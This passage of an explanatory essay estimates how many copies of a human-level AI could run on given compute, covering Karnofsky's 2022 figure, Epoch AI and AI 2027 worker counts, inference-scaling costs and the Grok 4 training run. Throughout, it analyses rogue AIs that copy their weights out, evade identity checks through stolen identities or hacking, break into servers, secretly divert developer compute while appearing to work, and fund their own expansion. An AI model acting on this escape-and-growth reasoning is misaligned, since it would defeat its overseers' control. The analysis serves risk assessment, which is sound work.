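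The scenario is pessimistic about using payments to stop rogue AIs. One cloud provider notices several accounts that make large purchases with cryptocurrency and run unusually demanding workloads, and concludes that the customer may be a highly capable AI. Reporting it would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access to them. Governments later require thorough identity checks, over the objections of providers that profit from rogue customers. Many of the AIs get past the checks with stolen identities, hacking or paid human helpers. Although the scenario is fictional, a real provider would also lose income by reporting a paying customer. Renting also carries a risk for the AI, because whoever controls the machine can copy the model.

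The two sides disagree less about scale than about shutdown. Those who think a full shutdown would be difficult do not claim that rogue AIs could get even 5 percent of the world's GPUs, or as many as a well-funded company. They expect the AIs' position to worsen over time, as producers handle new chips with more care. Five percent of the forecast stock for the end of 2026 would be 2.2 million H100s, enough for 1.1 million two-GPU instances but only about 70,000 instances of a model the size of Kimi K3. Ånestrand's million copies would therefore fit within that 5 percent if the model is small or many copies share each server, but not if each copy is a separate instance of a very large model like Agent-2.

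The copies' survival also depends on how hard people try to shut them down. A few hundred instances running petty scams may survive because nobody thinks they justify a large operation, while a group that attacks power grids would draw a much more determined response. Human criminals would also compete for the same GPUs, and many already have money and contacts. A small population that causes little trouble is therefore the most likely to last, and it would be much smaller than the one in the scenario.

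Some researchers who doubt that self-replication is a threat on its own still worry that it could undermine a slowdown. If governments and companies agreed to pause training more capable models, rogue AIs would not be bound by the agreement and might catch up with them or overtake them. A counterargument is that a world able to coordinate such a pause could also cut off most of the rogue AIs' compute. To catch up, the AIs would also have to train a successor, and thousands of separately rented GPU pairs are badly suited to that.

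## A training cluster's worth of copies: Karnofsky's 2022 estimate

The rogue AIs in Ånestrand's scenario reach a million copies by renting servers a few at a time. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, got a much larger number by asking how many copies a developer could run on the computers it had just used for training. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, he concludes that whoever builds the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argues that this many AIs could defeat humanity even without superhuman abilities.

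### The calculation and its inputs

The arithmetic takes up one footnote. Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the two gives the time for which the training compute could run a single copy:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. The unit is the copy-year, one copy working for one year. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the training chips could run 317 million copies for the next year. If it took 100 days, the cluster must be 3.65 times as fast as in the one-year case, and it could run almost 1.2 billion copies for 100 days.

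Karnofsky adapted both inputs from Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which uses the human brain and other biological reference points to estimate how much compute transformative AI (TAI) would need, meaning AI that would change the world profoundly. Cotra puts the brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s and a transformative model at about 10^16, because she expected AI designs to be less efficient than the brain. Karnofsky describes his 10^14 as about a tenth of the report's central estimate. That is correct for the brain estimate, but 10^14 is a hundredth of Cotra's estimate for the model. At 10^16 FLOP/s per copy, his training compute would be enough for 3.2 million copy-years.

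His 10^30 FLOP for training is about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036 and near the 30th percentile of Cotra's estimate for "short-horizon" training. The horizon is roughly how long a model must work before the training program can score the result. Short horizons range from a second to about 17 minutes, and Cotra's median for them is 10^31 FLOP. Her median rises to 3×10^34 for horizons of minutes to days and to 10^38 for horizons of hours to decades.

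Karnofsky says the report's central assumptions would make the population even larger. That is true for the longer horizons, where 3×10^34 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s per copy give 95 billion copy-years. The short-horizon median gives only 32 million copy-years, a tenth of his figure.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra's forecasts were close on spending and the price of compute but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Better algorithms tripled training efficiency each year, while she had expected an annual gain of about 30 percent. A human-level system may therefore need much less than 10^30 FLOP to train. This would bring such a system closer, but it could also reduce the number of copies its developer can run. If training took 10^28 FLOP and running a copy still took 10^14 FLOP/s, the training compute could run 3.2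 million copies for a year. The number stays at 317 million only if the compute needed to run a copy falls by the same factor as the compute needed for training.

### From training data to copies

The compute used to train a language model could instead generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on (3D), or 45 trillion for the example model. A larger model needs more compute per token for both training and running, by the same factor, so the number of parameters cancels out and only the amount of training data matters. A copy that produces 50 tokens a second makes about 1.6 billion a year, so 45 trillion tokens are enough for about 28,500 copy-years. The 2,500 GPUs used for training could run 250,000 copies at once, or 100 per GPU, for 42 days.

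Cotra's training formula similarly multiplies the compute for each second of the model's work by the number of seconds of work in the training data. Dividing that product by the compute needed to run the model for one second gives that number of seconds. Karnofsky's copies can work for 317 million years in total because, in this framework, the training data contains 317 million years of experience.

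Karnofsky's estimate is about 11,000 times the example model's. He assumes 280,000 times as much training compute, but each copy takes 25 times as much compute to run, 10^14 FLOP/s instead of 4×10^12. At 50 tokens a second, that corresponds to a model with a trillion active parameters. Training that model with 10^30 FLOP would take about 170 quadrillion tokens, while GLM-5's developers used 28.5 trillion.

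Under the 3D relation, if a developer puts all its additional training compute into a larger model, the training cluster can run no more copies than before. If it instead increases parameters and data tenfold each, training compute rises a hundredfold and the number of copies rises tenfold.

This choice greatly affects forecasts. Suppose that a human-level model takes 2×10^29 FLOP and 100 days to train, and that 13 tokens a second count as one worker. If its developer used only 300 billion training tokens, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020, the training cluster could run about 7,800 workers. If running the model instead took 3.5×10^11 FLOP per token, a common estimate for GPT-4, the same cluster could run about 5 billion.

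### Why memory lowers the real output

The figure of 100 copies per GPU is based only on arithmetic capacity. The dense example model's weights take up half of an H100's memory, and splitting the rest among 100 copies leaves 0.4 GB each for the KV cache, which is far too little for long texts. If each copy needed the 6.7 GB that Llama 2-13B uses for 8,192 tokens, only five would fit. With a cache one fifth that size, 29 would fit.

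Those 29 copies would also run more slowly than 50 tokens a second, because the GPU has to read nearly 80 GB of weights and caches for each step and can do so only about 42 times a second. Together the copies would produce about 1,200 tokens a second, compared with 5,000 if arithmetic were the only limit. Over the GPU-hours of the training run, that comes to about 11 trillion tokens, or 6,900 copy-years at 50 tokens a second, instead of 45 trillion tokens.

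In this example, the chip runs at about 10 percent of its peak arithmetic rate, compared with 40 percent during training. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 percent for inference at OpenAI, partly based on its estimates for two other large models. For the example model, this range gives between 3,600 and 21,000 copy-years. Efficient serving can get close to the 3D figure, but a developer that switches its cluster from training to inference would probably get less.

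### What counts as one worker

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with the chips it had for running models. It put those chips at about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which can do around 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, a rough guess for GPT-5, these chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two and got a median of 19 trillion.

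Epoch AI converts these tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could deploy 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

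Epoch AI notes that dividing the same compute by 10^15 FLOP/s, an estimate for the human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s would give about 1.2 million. Epoch AI also stresses that GPT-5 could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because the worker count covers only tasks the model can already do.

AI 2027 estimates the number of copies from chip memory instead of arithmetic operations. It assumes a 2027 chip for running models that has 17.8 terabytes of memory, and a model with 10 trillion parameters stored at half a byte each. The weights take up 5 terabytes. After other uses, about 11 terabytes remain for caches, which is enough for 440 copies with texts of 20,000 tokens. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

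Running fewer copies makes each one faster. If the developer spreads each server instance over ten chips and gives it only ten copies, the thousand chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, but total output falls to about one fifteenth. The forecast uses a compromise for its leading company, which goes from 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 to 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Its summary gives about a million copies for the end of 2027.

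These copies use only 6 percent of the company's compute. The forecast doesn't assign them more because AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and additional copies would soon be waiting for results. A developer that devoted its whole cluster to copies, as in Karnofsky's calculation, would have more researchers but no compute left for their experiments.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" whose training resources could run "millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed. These figures are part of a definition, not the result of a calculation. The instances are copies in the sense used here because each can work on its own task. A million of them at that speed would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Amodei also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses as a thought experiment.

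| Estimate | Compute | One worker | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | a training run of 10^30 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP/s for a year | about 300 million |
| Epoch AI | 480,000 H100-equivalents | a person's eight-hour day, in tokens | 7 million |
| AI 2027 | 400,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents | one copy at 230 to 430 tokens a second | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Amodei | the cluster that trained the model | one copy at 10 to 100 times human speed | "millions" |

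The definition of a worker can matter more than the amount of hardware, as applying several definitions to the example model's training compute shows. All the figures use the full 3.6×10^24 FLOP, or 45 trillion tokens, and leave out the memory limits.

| One worker | Worker-years |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's estimate for the brain | 114 |
| 10^14 FLOP/s, Karnofsky's assumption | 1,140 |
| 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, from METR's tasks | 15,000 to 154,000 |
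| 50 tokens a second, day and night | 28,500 |
| 240,000 tokens a day, from human thinking speed | 514,000 |

The highest figure is about 4,500 times the lowest, for the same chips and the same model. Definitions based on tokens have the advantage that they can be checked against a model's work on real tasks. They also change with the model, since one that reasons longer before answering needs more tokens for the same job.

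### An AI that has only the weights

Karnofsky's estimate applies to whoever controls the training cluster. An AI that has copied its weights to a rented server starts with only that server, and has to pay for any additional chips or break into someone else's machines.

Karnofsky discusses this case in an appendix, imagining that humans run human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's computers. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares such a world to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies, recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more hardware. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers for quantitative trading. This argument about growth from a small start doesn't rely on the figure of 300 million copy-years.

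The estimate applies more directly to an AI that stays on its developer's servers. Karnofsky also describes AIs that find security holes in those servers and use the machines for their own purposes while appearing to do useful work. They would have access to the cluster without paying for it. But the developer expects useful work from the chips it bought, and each chip the AIs divert reduces the work they can deliver.

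For an AI outside the cluster, the main obstacle is the total compute required. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation can run four of Karnofsky's copies. Running all 317 million at once would take about 79 million H100s, the same number needed to train the model in a year. That is almost twice the world stock that AI 2027 forecasts for the end of 2026. Renting them at two dollars per H100-hour would cost about $1.4 trillion a year.

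Each copy, however, would cost only about $4,400 a year. A software engineer earns that in 44 to 88 hours at the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumes. If a copy could do such work, it would pay for itself within weeks and could then pay for others. Some people who work on these estimates therefore think a training cluster is the wrong limit on the number of copies. In their view, an AI that turns compute into income could keep outbidding other customers until its copies ran on most of the world's chips.

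The low rent might not last, though. If human-level AI were widely available, legitimate companies could run it too, and would bid up chip prices until a copy earned little more than its rent. Karnofsky notes that an escaped AI would have little competition for servers if humans ran few AIs of their own. The AI could then grow most easily where human-level models are rare, but there it would also have to obtain the weights despite the restrictions.

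Growing from 100 copies to 317 million would take about 22 doublings. At six to seven weeks per doubling, the rate in Ånestrand's scenario for early 2027, that would take between two and a half and three years, even if chip supply never slowed the growth.

An AI could benefit from running fewer copies. With one percent of the 79 million H100s, it could run one percent of the copies, or about 3 million. Training the model on those chips would take a hundred years. With 250 H100s, it could run 1,000 copies for about $4.4 million a year. If the model had a trillion parameters at one byte each, its weights would fit on 13 H100s. The 250 chips could then hold 19 server instances, each in a different data centre.

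This advantage depends on the size of the model. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is about 3×10^14 parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as Kimi K3 has. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 3,750 H100s, more than the 2,500 that train the example model in six weeks. An AI of that size could not spread by renting small amounts of compute, because running even one copy would take a large cluster with fast links.

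## Copies that think longer: OpenAI's o3 and the cost of inference

Karnofsky assumed that every copy uses a fixed amount of compute. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models' performance on hard tasks by using much more compute to run them. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and some systems also make many attempts at the same task and choose among the results. Both methods increase the compute each copy uses without increasing the number of weights in the model.

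### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

An early and extreme example is the preview of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI presented in December 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Each task in the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

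ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 unpublished tasks. With 6 attempts per task, o3 scored 75.7 percent at a cost of $26 per task. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5 percent at $4,560 per task. Paying a person to solve a task cost about $5.

OpenAI's o3 produced about 335,000 tokens per task at the low setting and 57 million at the high setting. Both work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the model made more attempts at the high setting, not longer ones. Most of the extra attempts must have run in parallel, because 170 times as much compute took only about ten times as long (13.8 minutes per task instead of 1.3).

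The dollar figures are retail prices, not hardware costs. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by OpenAI's price for a comparable model, and it has changed the price it uses twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for 400 public tasks at the low setting, which works out to $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize later used the price of o1-pro, apparently about $600 per million tokens, and since December 2025 it has used $80. The listed cost of the same high-setting task was therefore about $3,400 at first, then $34,000, and is now $4,560.

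An AI that has the weights pays for GPUs instead of tokens. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but the dense example model can stand in for it. With memory limits included, one H100 ran 29 copies of that model, which together produced about 1,200 tokens a second. At this rate, 57 million tokens take 13 GPU-hours, or $26 at two dollars an hour. For one copy to produce them in 13.8 minutes, it needs 57 H100s, which could otherwise run about 1,650 ordinary copies.

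Newer models solve the same puzzles for far less money. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of several, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes ARC Prize's result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
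| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

o3 costs about 8,800 times as much per task as Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high setting, and 50 times as much at its low setting. The low-setting comparison is the more cautious guide to progress. Vahdati and colleagues calculate a 390-fold fall in cost between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro but attribute most of it to fewer parallel attempts. An AI that rents GPUs would still save money by needing fewer attempts.

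The price of doing general work has probably fallen less than the price of solving these puzzles. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training tasks. Vahdati and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the later improvement comes from better reasoning and how much from contaminated training data or tuning to the benchmark.

### Ord's argument: the same chips run fewer copies

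Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this kind of scaling reduces the number of copies that can run on the same chips. A developer pays for more pre-training once, and every copy benefits, but someone has to pay for more inference each time the model is used. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach some level of ability, the chips that trained it can run only one percent as many copies at that level. Karnofsky's 317 million copy-years would fall to about 3.2 million.

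The rent per copy rises by the same factor. One of Karnofsky's copies costs about 50 cents an hour, since four of them share an H100. With 100 times the inference, it costs $50 an hour, the low end of what Epoch AI assumes a software engineer earns. A copy that would have paid for itself within weeks would roughly break even and leave no money to launch others. Ord expects a similar effect on legitimate companies. If the first human-level systems cost more to run than people earn, their owners would have no profits to spend on more chips and copies.

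Having the weights also matters less in this situation. Ord imagines that training compute stays at GPT-4's level while developers scale up inference a hundredfold. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls every year, but still has to pay for all the inference. At the scale companies use their leading models, inference would be most of the total cost. An AI that copies its own weights out of a developer's data centre is in the same position as the thief.

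In October 2025, the research institute GovAI published a more qualified version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Ord now says that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, but he makes an exception for people who want excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information for a biological weapon. They can pay for a lot of inference on each task. Inference scaling puts more models within their reach, because a weaker model may be good enough if it thinks for long enough.

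The exception could apply to an escaped AI too. Ord points out that a user can choose the amount of inference for each task, using perhaps 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematical problem as on a simple one. If one task in a hundred needs 100 times the usual compute and the rest need the usual amount, the average roughly doubles. The AI could then run about half as many copies, rather than the one percent it could run if every task needed the extra inference. It could, for example, use more inference to work out how to break into a server than to answer an email.

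In a footnote, Ord notes that the developer could instead run as many copies as before, each a hundred times slower. Amodei's copies, which work at 10 to 100 times human speed, would then work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. The total work per day is the same either way, but an AI with a deadline, for example because a provider may soon close its account, would probably prefer fewer, faster copies.

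Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the AI safety training programme MATS, applied the same reasoning to Karnofsky's scenario in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025). He finds a takeover by hundreds of millions of copies "much less plausible" if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as o3, which was originally priced at about $3,000 per task. Kidd expects the first such models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed, which would reduce the total to 317,000 copy-years. He also expects them to have fewer parameters than equally capable models that rely on pre-training, which would make them easier to steal, but a thief would need a lot of money to make much use of them.

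Kidd's argument depends on the high price lasting, but he estimates that inference costs fall about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase disappears in three years. In the comments, the writer Gwern also objected that a developer with an expensive reasoning model doesn't have to sell its output. The developer can use the successful attempts as training data, so that the next model finds the same answers with much less search. In Gwern's account, customers may never be offered the expensive model. This approach helps a developer more than an escaped AI, because distilling the answers into a new model is itself a form of training.

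### Trading training for inference

Epoch AI's formula quantifies this trade-off: output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies do twice the work, so output equals I multiplied by some function of T. The second is that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of x and keep output constant by raising inference compute by a factor of x^c. Setting x equal to T shows that the function of T is T^c multiplied by a constant, which gives the formula.

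With c = 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times the inference compute for the same output. Suppose the example model, trained for 2.5 million GPU-hours, does some job on 100 H100s. A version trained for 250,000 GPU-hours would need 1,000 H100s to do the same job. Training it takes 2.25 million fewer GPU-hours, but running it takes 900 more GPUs, which use up that saving in 2,500 hours, or 104 days.

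The result depends heavily on the value of c, which is uncertain. In the earlier essay, Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 orders of magnitude). In the GovAI report, he gives a factor of 3 to 10. In Epoch AI's terms, that range puts c between 1 and about 2.1.

| Pre-training that 10× inference replaces | c | H100s the less-trained model needs | Time until the saving is gone |
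|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1 | 1,000 | 104 days |
| 5× (0.7 orders of magnitude) | 1.4 | 2,700 | 36 days |
| 3× | 2.1 | 12,500 | 8 days |

The compute saved on training lasts longer when the workload is smaller. If the fully trained model needs only 10 H100s and c is 1, the less-trained version needs 90 more, and the extra inference takes almost three years to use up the savings. An AI running few copies should therefore have them think longer, while an AI running many has reason to train a successor.

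### Where extra inference stops helping

This trade has limits, and repeated attempts are the simplest example. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, 100 independent attempts include at least one success 63 percent of the time, and 1,000 almost always do. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts include a success only 0.1 percent of the time. Something also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. This is easy for a computer program that passes or fails a test, but with a plan to win over a human ally, the AI may not find out which attempt was good until it has acted on one. Ord likewise expects extra inference to help most where a solution can be checked objectively.

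Longer reasoning also has limits. Ord writes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude of additional inference, and Gwern compares search to a stimulant that works at once and then stops helping. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a newer benchmark of interactive games, states that a model's score typically approaches a ceiling as the model gets more time to think. The o3 preview had not clearly reached a ceiling, but each tenfold increase in compute added only about five percentage points to its score, and with 1,024 attempts it still failed on about 9 percent of the public tasks.

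In his earlier essay, Ord cites o3 as evidence that developers can scale inference 10,000-fold without a plateau. The comparison is between o1-mini, the smallest of OpenAI's reasoning models at the time, and o3 at its highest setting, so it combines the effects of more inference and a better model. ARC Prize attributed o3's lead over the GPT series to o3's architecture and wrote that nobody could have got the same results by giving GPT-4 more compute.

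Later in 2025, Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet that he assumes it was built on. He measured how much better the newer model did with the same number of tokens, and how much more it gained from longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
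|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Most of the gain came from inference, at up to 30 times the cost per answer on the first benchmark. But reinforcement learning taught the model to use such long reasoning. The older Sonnet would not have gained as much from the same number of tokens. An AI that escapes with the weights of a reasoning model keeps this ability, and the developer has already paid for the training.

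Epoch AI's model includes the limit by keeping the ratio of training to inference compute within fixed bounds. Ord's range gives a rough idea of how much substitution those bounds allow. If gains level off after a thousandfold increase in inference, longer thinking can substitute for training a successor with 27 to 1,000 times as much pre-training, but no more than that, however many GPUs the AI rents. Thinking that long on every task would multiply the rent by a thousand.

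Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that anyone willing to build a system that uses more inference can already do better than the best packaged products. Mowshowitz replies that working out how to spend the money well is a large part of the cost. An AI that rents a thousand GPUs still needs software that divides up a problem, compares the attempts and drops the hopeless ones.

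### Does the cost persist?

The price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, though the drop varied widely by task. Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that a given level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while benchmark runs with frontier models cost 3 to 18 times more. Buyers who always want the best model can therefore pay more even as older levels of ability get cheaper.

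Prices in 2026 fit this pattern. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) compares three sizes of an OpenAI model released in July. The largest, Sol, scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index. The smallest, Luna, scored 51 and cost about 80 percent less per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored one point more than Sol and cost about three times as much.

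Ord thinks the burden will last because nobody can spread the cost of inference over many users, as a developer does with the cost of training. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI's February 2026 reply, agrees with much of his analysis but argues that he overstates how long the burden will last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls so fast. It adds that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that developers have probably made it more efficient since o1 and o3.

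Ord and Epoch AI are both right, but about different times. Ord's position holds when a model first reaches a new level of ability and extra inference is the only way to get there, while Epoch AI's holds for the same level of ability a year or two later. Ord's position matters more for Karnofsky's scenario, which concerns the moment when human-level AI first exists, and Epoch AI's matters more for an AI that survives on rented servers for years.

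Such an AI might not benefit fully from falling prices, though. Prices fall partly because of cheaper chips and better serving software, which help any model, and partly because newer models do the same work with fewer parameters or fewer tokens. An AI that insists on running its own weights can't benefit from the newer models' efficiency. To do so, it would have to hand its work to a model that someone else trained, which might not share its goals.

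### Renting GPUs for copies that think longer

If each copy used compute at the rate of the o3 preview's high setting, 44 copies of the example model would need about 2,500 H100s, as many as its six-week training run used. Getting frontier performance from every copy can therefore take as many chips for inference as for training. Renting the chips for each copy would cost $114 an hour, or about $1 million a year.

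Those chips are still much easier to rent than a training cluster. If the 1,024 attempts at a task are independent, they can run on servers in different countries, and only the answers have to be sent between them. Ord similarly argues that inference scaling reduces the need for a single huge data centre. The AI can also adjust how much compute it uses from hour to hour. If it loses half its servers, it can make half as many attempts and accept somewhat worse answers, whereas a training run that loses half its chips takes twice as long.

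If the cost of the same ability falls five- to tenfold a year and the AI switches to newer models, a copy that needs 57 H100s today will need 6 to 11 after one year and at most two or three after two years. By then, the leading companies will probably be using far more inference on better models, so a population of copies running on small amounts of rented compute can become cheaper to run every year and still remain behind those companies.

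## Training at the frontier: xAI's Colossus and Grok 4

Running copies that think longer can take thousands of GPUs, but those GPUs can be in different countries. A frontier training run needs far more chips, all working on one job. The best-documented example is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, trained the model at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 140 times as much as the example run.

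In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Later models have probably taken more compute, but developers of closed models rarely publish the figures. Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on such models after early 2025, and its estimate of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is speculative. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 took about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, but there appears to be no public estimate for a closed 2026 model to check this against.

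### The data centres

xAI began converting a former Electrolux building into Colossus in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in its database of data centres, puts the site at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by early September, a little over four months later. By March 2025 it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, with 278 megawatts (MW) of power for computing hardware. The capital cost was about $10.5 billion.

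xAI's second site in Memphis is several times larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that by mid-2026 it had 946 MW and the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, at a cost of $35.8 billion. At the rate assumed for the example run, 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per H100, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in 13 days. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, slightly ahead in power at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 still has more computing capacity, because its chips do more arithmetic per watt.

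### What the run would cost to rent

Performing 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million GPU-hours at 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, or 145,000 H100s running for 100 days. Air and colleagues' price for a two-H100 machine works out to $2.50 to $4 per GPU-hour, so the final run alone would cost $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion.

Epoch AI gives a lower figure, $490 million, based on an estimated 246 million H100-hours at an assumed rent of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. If the run took 5×10^26 FLOP, the chips would have averaged about 56 percent of their peak rate, well above the 40 percent assumed here. Epoch AI stresses that xAI's public statements are often vague, so both the FLOP and the GPU-hours are uncertain. Rental prices have risen about 30 percent in 2026, which would raise the $490 million to about $640 million.

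The run may have taken more GPU-hours than this. At the launch, xAI indicated that Grok 4's pre-training had used as much compute as Grok 3's, so the increase over Grok 3 came mainly from reinforcement learning. Some people who follow AI compute estimate that chips do only a third to a quarter as much useful arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning as during pre-training. They put the whole run nearer 4×10^26 FLOP, but by their estimate each FLOP of reinforcement learning would take three or four times as many GPU-hours as a FLOP of pre-training.

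A developer also pays for the experiments before the final run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who considers these experiments essential because a developer wants to know its algorithms are right before committing the compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. If xAI is similar, its experiments would at least double the bill, to between $1.7 billion and $2.8 billion.

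AI 2027 assumes nearly the opposite for 2024, with 40 percent of OpenAI's compute going to training runs and only 4 percent to research experiments. In its forecast, experiments don't overtake training until the second half of 2027. AI 2027 calls its breakdown a best guess, and it counts attempts to scale up to the next generation as training, so different definitions of an experiment may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

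An escaped AI might avoid some of this cost by taking its developer's training code and research notes. Without them, a large budget may not be enough. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had made.

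An AI with fewer chips could try to compensate by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training runs. But with a tenth of the chips (14,500 H100s), the Grok 4 run would take 1,000 days. If better algorithms keep tripling training efficiency each year, an AI with access to them would finish sooner by waiting a year and then starting a run of 333 days. At that rate of progress, waiting leads to an earlier finish whenever a run would otherwise last longer than about 11 months.

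### Why the chips have to be together

Since xAI has not published Grok 4's size, we use a larger hypothetical model to show how such a run divides its work. The model is dense, with one trillion parameters in 128 layers, and each layer passes 25,600 numbers per token to the next. With 5×10^26 FLOP, a developer could train it on about 83 trillion tokens. At the memory per parameter that How To Scale Your Model gives for a 13-billion-parameter model, the weights and update statistics would take up about 11 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 135 H100s. Even a single copy therefore has to be spread over many servers. In this example, it is spread over 32 servers with 256 GPUs in total, and each server holds four layers.

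Tensor parallelism splits each layer among several GPUs, here the eight in a server. Each GPU multiplies the incoming numbers by its slice of the weights, which gives only part of the result. The eight GPUs have to add up their parts before any can continue, and they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. Each server runs its block of layers and sends the results to the server with the next block, and in the backward pass the gradients travel the other way. This takes much less communication, but servers at the end of the line are idle until the first results reach them. Splitting the batch into small pieces reduces this idle time. In the simplest schedule, 32 servers are idle about half the time with 32 pieces and 11 percent of the time with 256.

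Data parallelism divides each batch among groups of chips, as in the example run. Here each group has 256 GPUs, so a cluster of 145,000 GPUs fits about 570 groups. Each GPU averages its gradients only with the GPUs that hold the same part of the model in the other groups. With batches of 134 million tokens, as in Arcee's run, this averaging happens about every 14 seconds.

The table shows how long the communication takes on a cluster's links and on an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second.

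| Method | What moves | How often | On cluster links | At one gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
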